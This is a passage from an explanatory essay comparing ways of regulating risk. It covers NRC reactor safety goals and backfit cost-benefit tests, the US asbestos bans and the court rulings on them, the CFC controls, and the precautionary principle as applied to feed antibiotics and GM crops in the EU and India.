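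Neither goal limits the total number of deaths. The advisory committee noted in 1985 that the cancer goal is about individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people an accident affects. If the population around a plant doubles, the expected number of deaths roughly doubles, but the plant still meets the goal. Under the 0.1% rule, reactors could also become more dangerous and still comply if the NRC updated its baseline after a rise in road deaths or drug overdoses.

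The NRC also needed a measure that engineers could use without modelling how radiation spreads through a town. It omitted the 1983 objective on core melts from the final policy, but the advisory committee kept pressing for it. In 1990 the Commission accepted a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a subsidiary benchmark.

A person's risk is again the frequency of core damage multiplied by the chance that it kills them. A plant exactly at the core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 therefore meets the cancer goal of 2 in a million if an accident would give the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. In the most frequent variant of the two-reactor earthquake described earlier, that chance was about 0.17%, so a plant can miss the core damage benchmark by a wide margin and still meet the cancer goal.

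The NRC proposed a further guideline that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million per reactor-year. This is stricter than the committee's advice, which was that a core melt should have less than a one in ten chance of causing such a release. A plant that only just met the committee's limits, with a core melt once in 10,000 years, would have a large release once in 100,000 years on average, ten times as often as the guideline allows.

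### Why missing a goal does not close a plant

The NRC's goals are not risk limits in the sense used here. The NRC describes its 1986 policy statement as "not a regulation", although the statement has influenced how the agency decides whether to require improvements at existing plants. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000, but the NRC's own documents do not support this.

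By law, a plant must provide adequate protection, which the NRC judges mainly by compliance with its detailed rules on design and operation. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, the goals cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision, though a relevant result may be one factor in it. The NRC also stated that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The advisory committee wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and the Commission supported this in 1987.

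When a plant's estimated risk is too high, the usual response is to examine the plant more closely or upgrade it. The NRC may have to justify the cost of an upgrade. It can order a shutdown if it doubts that protection is adequate, as it considered doing at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2001, but no level of estimated risk triggers the order automatically.

This arrangement suits cases where risk estimates are weak. In 1987 the committee blamed the goals' limitations on "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but it still thought that staff would make more consistent decisions with the numbers than without them. However, a goal without consequences loses much of the appeal of a limit. If the regulator can always decide afterwards that a miss is tolerable, the acceptable level of risk has not really been fixed before the dispute.

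### The 2025 order and the 2026 rules

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, sets deadlines for its decisions, and requires it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. That model applies the straight-line assumption to radiation, so any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Replacing it with a model that treats low doses as harmless would reduce a plant's estimated cancer risk even if the plant and the goal stayed the same.

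The rules the NRC completed in autumn 2026 mainly affect evidence and procedure. In October it allowed companies to support a licence application with test data from reactors built for the Department of Energy or the military. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Some commenters objected that the demonstration programmes use different risk thresholds and containment practices, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and hold applicants to the same requirements as before, and it added a subsection to the rule to make this clear.

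A second rule, published in November, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule. Neither rule raises the level of risk that a plant is allowed to pose. But opponents may have less time to challenge a risk estimate, and the NRC may have fewer experienced staff to check it. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

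The NRC also proposed larger changes. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing in July, and *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reported a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight in September. Rewriting the regulations does not by itself change the safety goals, because the goals are a policy statement.

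### How far to trust the numbers

The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the NRC in 1975 and led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, introduced the first method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor. His team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each event, they traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along every path that ended in a melted core. They added the results to get a core melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

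Multiplying failure probabilities can greatly underestimate the risk if the failures are connected. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance is about 1 in 900. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once.

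At the NRC's request, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and reported in 1978. The reviewers supported the method and recommended using it more widely. But they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and they could not tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. They also criticised the executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

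Much of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted two months later. American power reactors had then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such an accident by that date was under 3%. The accident still gave the method some support, because the study had warned that small leaks and human error were among the main sources of risk. The accident began with a minor fault and a stuck valve, and operators made it worse.

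Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000. However, the three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same earthquake and tsunami, so there were only three separate accidents. At the benchmark rate, about two would be expected, and three or more would occur by chance about 32% of the time. At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more falls to about 8%. If the rate at all these plants had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 900.

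The record is therefore consistent with the NRC's benchmark, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the world's reactors have on average been ten times safer than that.

The industry replies that an average over seventy years is a poor guide to the risk from a plant running today. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building, and Western regulators would not have licensed its design. Operators changed their training and equipment after Three Mile Island, and many added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. Core damage also does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment held and little radiation escaped.

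These are fair points, and the containment argument is the strongest because the NRC's main goals concern deaths. It is riskier to exclude past accidents on the grounds that engineers have learned from them. Before 2011, few assessments would have given much weight to a single wave disabling three reactors, and the next accident may also follow a path that nobody has modelled. The roughly 6,000 reactor-years since then without another core melt do not settle the matter either, because at a rate of one melt per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 55% chance of seeing none over that period.

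Operating experience can barely test estimates for the rarer events. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, operators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an event. For the NRC's large-release guideline of 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors 30,000 years. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a core melt frequency far below 1 in 10,000, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases after a core melt, so that public safety would not depend entirely on the core melt estimate being right.

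## Banning when expected costs exceed benefits: asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals

Regulators using a cost-benefit test consider the cost of a ban in every case, whereas those using a risk limit consider it only when setting the limit. Under a cost-benefit test, regulators may leave a dangerous product on sale because people would lose too much without it, or ban a fairly safe one because a good substitute costs almost nothing.

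### The break-even probability

Suppose a regulator must either ban a product or permit it, without knowing whether it is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly banning it, meaning what people lose if the product was harmless after all, and let *B* be the cost of wrongly permitting it. A ban then has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and permission has an expected cost of pB. Banning is cheaper if

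pB > (1 − p)A, and so p > A/(A + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If A is $10 billion and B is $990 billion, that probability is 10/1,000, or 1%. At a 2% probability of harm, permitting the product has an expected cost of $19.8 billion, and banning it has an expected cost of $9.8 billion. At 0.5%, the expected cost is about $5 billion for permitting it and about $10 billion for banning it.

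The regulator needs to judge only whether *p* is above or below 1%, not estimate it precisely. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs. It rises to about 2% if the cost of a mistaken ban doubles, and falls to about 0.1% if the cost of a mistaken permission increases tenfold. For a loss as large as human extinction, the threshold would be close to zero.

B has to be a net figure, because banning a harmful product also gives up its benefits. If a product would do $1,000 billion of damage and provide $400 billion of benefits, B is $600 billion and the break-even probability is 40%. An analyst who forgot to subtract the benefits would get 29% and recommend a ban too readily.

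The formula also compares only two choices, a ban and permission without controls. In the first example, suppose the probability of harm is 5%, and a safety control costing $1 billion would cut it to 0.5%. The expected cost is then $49.5 billion for permission without the control, $9.5 billion for a ban, and about $6 billion for permission with the control. The ban is much better than doing nothing but worse than the control. A US court struck down the best-known ban of this kind largely because the regulator had not calculated the expected cost of permission with controls.

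### Valuing deaths, delays and substitutes

Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life. This is the total that a large group would pay for a small reduction in each member's risk that prevents one death among them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. This does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. Economists often infer the value from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the value is again $10 million. This estimate is less reliable when workers don't know the risk or aren't free to take another job.

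The EPA's guidelines recommend valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11 million in 2023 prices. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023.

Analysts also discount future costs and benefits, because money not spent today can earn a return. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its value. At 3%, preventing a death in 30 years counts 41% as much as preventing one now, and at 7% it counts 13% as much. Discounting matters a great deal for asbestos, because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after someone inhales the fibres.

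The harm from substitutes counts too. If a ban on asbestos brakes prevented 100 cancer deaths but the new brakes caused 120 fatal crashes, the ban would cause 20 more deaths than it prevented, in addition to its financial cost.

### The 1989 asbestos ban

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which allowed it to restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages, the last in 1996. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, and would cost $450 million to $800 million depending on the price of substitutes.

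That comes to between $3 million and $5.4 million for each discounted death. The EPA's current value of a statistical life is about $4.5 million in 1989 prices, so by that measure the ban as a whole was close to breaking even. But the figure varied widely between products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went through the agency's estimates product by product.

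| Product | Deaths prevented in 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

These products account for nearly all of the cost. Everything else, including vehicle brakes, accounts for at most about $90 million. The EPA expected the brake ban to prevent more than 102 deaths, so it cost less than $1 million per death prevented. On these figures, the EPA could easily have justified banning asbestos brakes under a cost-benefit test, but would have left pipe and shingles on the market.

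### Why the court struck it down

The Fifth Circuit also faulted the EPA for not evaluating milder controls. TSCA required the agency to control an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements", with options ranging from a total ban to warning labels and public notices. The EPA had compared a world with no further regulation to a world with no asbestos, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It saw no point in estimating the effect of milder controls, because no level of exposure was free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. It said the EPA should have started with the least burdensome option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a more burdensome one only if that was inadequate.

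This is a heavier burden of proof than under the break-even formula, because the regulator has to show that a ban is better than permission and also that every milder measure would fail.

The court struck down the brake ban because the EPA had not estimated how many skidding deaths or cancers the substitutes might cause. Smith called the ban the EPA's most impressive work and said the court would have been "tempted to uphold" it if the only dispute had been about the estimates of deaths and costs. Most new cars already had safe non-asbestos brakes. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and an engineering study commissioned by the EPA left open whether non-asbestos replacement parts would work as well in them. One of its authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any benefit to health.

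The court made the same complaint about pipe, where the main alternatives were PVC and ductile iron. The EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might pose as much cancer risk to an individual as making asbestos pipe. Smith's comparison is weaker. He compared the three deaths that the pipe ban would prevent with an estimate of up to twenty deaths a year from PVC plants. But that estimate covered PVC plants in general, when the relevant number was the extra deaths from making enough PVC to replace asbestos pipe.

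The court also faulted the EPA for discounting deaths from the date of exposure instead of the date of injury. For a cancer that takes 30 years to appear, this overstates the benefit by a factor of about 2.4 at the EPA's 3% rate. The agency also understated the benefit by not counting lives saved after 2000, although a young worker would remain at risk for decades beyond that. It then cited those later lives as "unquantified benefits" that justified the high cost of the pipe ban. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits could "tip the balance in close cases", but he would not let the agency leave out benefits it could have estimated and then rely on them.

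The EPA also made a procedural error. After the hearings had closed, it adopted a new method that estimated exposure to some products based on similar activities. The new method raised the estimated deaths prevented from 120 to 168 in one of the EPA's calculations, and opponents had no chance to challenge the method.

According to a footnote, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same thirteen years, more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save at a cost of a quarter of a billion dollars. The comparison is fair for those products but misleading for the whole rule, because most of the expected benefit came from brakes.

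The court vacated most of the rule. The EPA could still ban new uses of asbestos and products that had already left the US market by July 1989. It was also free to try again with better analysis, but according to Rothschild (2024), it did not try to ban any chemical's use under TSCA in the years after the ruling.

### The 2016 amendment

In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and took cost out of the finding of unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025). The EPA now works in two steps, much as it does for air pollutants under the vinyl chloride ruling. It first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", under the statutory text quoted in *Labor Council v. EPA*, a 2021 decision by another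 federal appeals court, the Second Circuit. If the risk is unreasonable, the EPA must restrict the chemical until it no longer is. The agency must then consider costs, benefits and alternatives, which can affect its choice of restriction and the deadline, and it may exempt a use if a ban would seriously disrupt the economy or national security. But it may no longer leave an unreasonable risk in place merely because removing it would cost more than the benefits are worth.

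The EPA generally judges cancer risks by comparing its estimates with benchmarks. For workers it uses an added lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, and in its asbestos evaluation it used 1 in a million for consumers and bystanders. The agency treats these benchmarks as guides and also considers how severe the harm is and how strong the evidence is. Even so, the amended law is closer to a risk limit than to the cost-benefit test the court applied in 1991.

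### The 2024 ban and its survival

In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the banned uses included sheet gaskets in chemical plants, some vehicle brakes, and the diaphragms that some factories use to make chlorine. Some of those factories have up to twelve years to stop using asbestos. The EPA links asbestos to more than 40,000 US deaths a year, but most of them result from past exposure, so a ban on new products cannot prevent them.

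Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban because workplace controls might be enough for some uses. It dropped the plan a few weeks later after protests, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups suing, a government lawyer argued at a 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

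On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The ban therefore remains in force, but the court has not ruled on whether it is lawful.

Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a different panel of the same court had reached the merits and struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule would have phased out all but 13 uses. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) reports that the EPA had to assess each use separately, take account of protective equipment, seriously consider feasible alternatives, and show that a ban was "necessary" to remove an unreasonable risk.

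The judges were especially critical of the exposure limits. The EPA had based its short-term limit of 16 parts per million on a single study of twelve people, while OSHA allowed 125, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. The court held that "unreasonable risk" must allow for some risk. It also treated the phrase as a legal standard, so exceeding the EPA's numerical benchmark does not by itself make a risk unreasonable, as the National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) explains.

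*East Fork* revives much of the practical effect of the least burdensome requirement without restoring the requirement itself, which Congress repealed. An agency that wants a ban must again explain why a milder measure would not work. The decision binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, but companies can often choose where to challenge a TSCA rule, so one strict circuit can affect the whole country. The parties had until 14 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

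### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Cost-benefit analysis can support a ban. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The EPA used TSCA to ban CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when pumps and other propellants were readily available.

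In 1988 the EPA issued a rule to carry out the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which countries would halve their production of the main CFCs and freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The legal test was precautionary because the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act if it could "reasonably" anticipate danger to public health. But the agency also estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion in 1985 prices, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

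The benefits were about 170 times the costs. If the ozone theory was either correct as modelled or completely wrong, and the country had to pay the $21 billion either way, the controls would have been worthwhile as long as the theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being correct. By 1988, scientists had found a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica and strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused it.

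The estimate was uncertain because it depended on cancer rates and populations many decades ahead. But even if the benefits had been 100 times smaller, they would still have been well above the costs. The EPA estimated that the controls would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had joined the treaty. This helps explain why the US government supported them under a president who generally opposed regulation.

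Companies found replacements for CFCs faster and more cheaply than many had predicted, and governments soon tightened the cuts into a phase-out. The 1989 asbestos rule relied on a similar hope that a ban would encourage people to invent substitutes. Smith accepted that this could happen but wanted a stronger case for a ban where no substitute yet existed. Hydrofluorocarbons, which were used to replace CFCs, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well.

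### The backfit rule for reactors

The NRC uses a cost-benefit test for improvements to plants it has already licensed. A "backfit" is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC requires because its rules or its interpretation of them have changed. Under the backfit rule, the agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost.

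The test does not apply to changes a plant needs to provide adequate protection or comply with existing rules. The NRC's first version of the rule, in 1985, left this exception unclear. A federal appeals court struck down that version in 1987 because the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC made the exception explicit in its 1988 revision.

The NRC's 1983 guideline set a value of $1,000 per person-rem, which the agency raised to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022. It calculates the $5,200 by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $9 million by a risk of about 5.8 fatal or comparably serious cancers per 10,000 person-rem.

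Suppose an accident would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem, and a new pump would reduce its frequency by 1 in 100,000 a year for 30 years. The pump would avert 600 person-rem on average. At $5,200 per person-rem, ignoring discounting, that is worth about $3.1 million, so a pump costing $2 million would pass the cost-benefit test. At the old value of $1,000, the benefit would have been $600,000 and the pump would have failed. The NRC also counts avoided property damage, which can be larger than the health benefit. If it abandoned the linear no-threshold model, many small doses would no longer count and fewer improvements would pass.

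After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff recommended adding filters, costing about $15 million each, to the emergency vents of some older reactors. The filters failed the cost-benefit test because the estimated frequency of accidents was so low. The staff argued that they were still worthwhile as a further layer of defence in case the estimates were wrong. The commissioners required stronger vents in 2013 but never required the filters. If the regulator can't justify an upgrade under this test, the reactor keeps running without it, so the burden of proof is on the regulator, as it was under TSCA in 1991.

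### Objections and replies

Critics argue that analysts give too little weight to whatever they cannot price. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argue that costs to industry are easy to add up, while many benefits to health and nature are never given a number. They also argue that the cost estimates are often too high because companies supply them. Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, accepts that some benefits are hard to measure. He recommends asking how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be for the rule to break even.

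Sunstein's method leads to different conclusions for different asbestos products. If preventing a death is valued at $4.5 million, the ban on gaskets would have had to prevent at least 46 deaths to break even. The EPA counted 32 prevented deaths, but only through 2000, so later ones could plausibly have made up the difference. The ban on pipes would have had to prevent at least 28 deaths, and the EPA counted three. The method doesn't help much when nobody can even roughly estimate the uncounted benefit.

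Critics also object that the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A brake mechanic may get cancer so that drivers can save a few dollars, and nobody compensates the mechanic. The value of a statistical life also depends on what people can afford to pay, so poorer people would count for less if regulators used separate values for rich and poor. US agencies avoid this by applying one average figure to everyone. Defenders add that strict rules can hurt poor people too, through higher prices and lost jobs, and that governments can redistribute money better through taxes than through safety rules. But governments don't usually do this, and a risk limit would protect the mechanic directly, regardless of how much drivers would save.

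The dispute over discounting is harder. At a 3% annual discount rate, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing about 19 deaths a century from now. Critics see no reason why a life should matter less because the death comes later. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, Smith answered that an agency that discounts costs must also discount benefits, or the comparison is skewed. Economists add that if agencies discounted only costs, postponing a safety measure would always look better, because acting next year would save as many lives at a lower present cost.

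In *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007), Sunstein and Arden Rowell, another legal scholar, defend discounting by arguing that analysts discount the money people would pay to reduce a risk, not the lives themselves. This argument works well for a worker who might pay today to avoid a cancer in 30 years, but less well for people not yet born, who cannot pay for protection now and may never receive the money saved by not protecting them. Sunstein and Rowell accept that choosing a discount rate cannot settle what the present generation owes to later ones, which is a separate moral question.

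## Banning before harm is proven: the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops

A cost-benefit test requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of harm, which regulators may not have for a new technology. A precautionary test lets them ban the technology anyway if serious harm is plausible.

The best argument for such a test is that some harms appear long after exposure, so a government that waits for proof can no longer prevent or reverse them. The European Commission argued in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) that a government can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure, even if the effects won't surface for ten or twenty years.

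### From German law to Wingspread

West German officials developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle, in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions that have appeared since. Each can be broken into three parts: the harm people fear, the evidence they require, and the remedy.

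| Version | Harm feared | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea ministers, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | No need for "absolutely clear" proof of a causal link | Controls on discharges may be necessary |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No need for full scientific certainty | Governments should not postpone cost-effective measures |
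| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | No need to establish cause and effect fully | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | No activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

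The Rio version is weak because it rules out only lack of certainty as a reason for delay, so a government may still decline to act if a measure would cost too much. The Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists, drops the references to cost and to serious or irreversible damage. Blackwelder's version, presented to a US Senate committee, is stricter still. Kaivanto observes that this version requires more certainty than a criminal conviction does, so in practice it would ban every new technology.

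All four versions describe how much proof a regulator can do without, but none sets the minimum evidence needed to justify acting. Most of the later disputes have been about that minimum.

A slight suspicion that a new crop harms butterflies could justify a monitoring programme without justifying a ban. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that critics overlook such alternatives to a ban when they treat precaution as hostility to technology. Precaution may also lead to stricter standards, labels, licences or a compensation scheme, and obstructing one line of innovation can help another. Resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops, for example, favoured marker-assisted breeding, in which breeders use genetic tests to choose which plants to cross.

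### The European Commission's conditions

By 2000 the European Union was in several trade disputes over food, and other countries suspected it of using precaution as an excuse for protectionism. The European Commission responded with guidelines. Officials may invoke the precautionary principle only if they have identified a possible harmful effect, evaluated the available science as completely as they can, and found the risk too uncertain to determine. They may rely on the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable.

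If officials then decide to act, their measures should meet six conditions:

1. They are proportional to the level of protection the EU has chosen, and do not aim at zero risk.
2. They treat comparable situations alike.
3. They are consistent with measures in similar fields where the science is complete.
4. They follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
5. Officials review them as the science develops.
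6. They can assign someone the responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response. It said officials should consider milder measures that give equal protection, such as reducing exposure or tightening controls. They should also examine costs, but more broadly than in a cost-benefit test, by considering public acceptability and giving health more weight than money.

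The sixth condition shifts the burden of proof only in some cases. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary of the guidelines, consumers usually have to show that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials taking precautionary action may require the producer to prove that there is no danger, but they must decide this case by case.

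A precautionary measure is provisional under these guidelines, but it has no fixed end date. It lasts as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Officials are supposed to keep research going to resolve the uncertainty. If nobody pays for that research, a provisional ban can last indefinitely.

The conditions also don't specify how much risk is acceptable. A measure must be proportional to the "chosen level of protection", and the Commission called that choice a political responsibility. Two governments could therefore follow every condition, read the same studies and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

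### The Pfizer ruling

In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance considered the minimum evidence needed for a precautionary ban. The case concerned antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in small amounts to make livestock grow faster. Scientists worried that this would breed resistant bacteria, which could pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the EU's member states, acting through the Council, banned four of these antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

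Pfizer first asked the court to suspend the ban while the case went on. The court's president refused in 1999. He reasoned that nobody could rule out a rise in resistance in human medicine, and that such a rise would have very serious consequences, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In the main case, the court set a lower and an upper limit on the evidence a regulator needs. The EU did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real or that the effects would be serious, but it could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rested on conjecture. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes both passages. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

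The evidence in the antibiotics case was well above the lower limit. Biologists already knew that bacteria can exchange resistance genes, and that resistance to virginiamycin can also protect bacteria against a related human drug. They did not know how often resistance moved from farm animals to people, or how many patients it would harm. The court also let the Council depart from its scientific advisers' opinion, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

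The ruling is less helpful when scientists disagree about whether a mechanism exists at all. "Purely hypothetical" excludes merely imagined dangers, but a regulator can nearly always find some data to cite. The test also sets no numerical threshold, so a one in a million chance of harm might pass because it has good laboratory support, while a much larger danger might fail because nobody has studied it.

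### Europe's halt on crop approvals

GM crops tested the principle on a larger scale. Breeders insert genes that let a plant, for example, tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Opponents feared new allergens, harm to other insects, and genes spreading to wild plants.

From October 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops, although no law prohibited approvals. In 1999 a group of member states announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and applications stalled. Several countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

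In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse*, written before the complaint, the law firm Keller & Heckman linked the dispute to the Pfizer ruling, which it saw as support for a "better safe than sorry" approach to biotechnology.

The WTO panel reported in 2006 that the EU had in practice maintained a general moratorium, which had caused "undue delay" in completing approvals. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. Its ruling allowed the EU to take time to evaluate a crop, but not to stop making decisions while it prepared better rules.

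The panel rejected the national bans for a different reason: there was enough scientific evidence for a risk assessment. WTO rules let a country take provisional measures when the evidence is "insufficient", as long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The panel concluded that this exception did not apply, since the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops. Those committees had found no new reason for concern. A government that disagrees with a completed assessment needs a different one that supports its ban.

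This is stricter than *Pfizer*, where the Council could draw its own conclusion from the studies its advisers had examined. The Commission had claimed in 2000 that precaution was already "a full-fledged and general principle of international law", but the WTO panel declined to decide whether it was.

### The national opt-out and gene editing

In 2015 a new EU directive let each country prohibit the cultivation of GM crops on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, even after the EU's food safety agency had found the crop safe. During a transitional period, a country could, without giving reasons, ask the company to exclude its territory. Seventeen countries did so, along with regions in Belgium and the United Kingdom. At the time, farmers in the EU were growing only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize.

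The opt-out ended much of the argument about evidence, because a country that objects to GM crops no longer has to claim that they are dangerous. Such a ban is more honest than a safety ban that no safety assessment supports, but it is closer to public refusal and has nothing to do with precaution in the sense of the *Pfizer* ruling.

With gene editing, breeders can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene, and the result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants still fall under the GM rules, partly because their risks might prove similar to those of older GM crops. Plants bred with radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, remained exempt because breeders had used these methods safely for decades.

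In 2023 the Commission proposed to relax this. Under its proposal, plants with no more than 20 genetic changes, all of a kind that conventional breeding could produce, would be exempt from most GM rules. Other edited plants would still need a risk assessment and approval. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, which both had to adopt formally before it could become law. Under the agreement, plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce known insecticides would not qualify for this exemption. The new approach follows the Commission's condition of consistency more closely than the 2018 ruling did, because similar plants would face similar rules however breeders had made them.

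### India, the Philippines and Mexico

In October 2009 India's regulator approved a Bt aubergine that resists the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that farmers otherwise spray heavily. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public hearings in seven cities and imposed a moratorium in February 2010. He cited the lack of independent testing, opposition from state governments and disagreement among scientists. The moratorium was to last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety to the satisfaction of the public and professionals.

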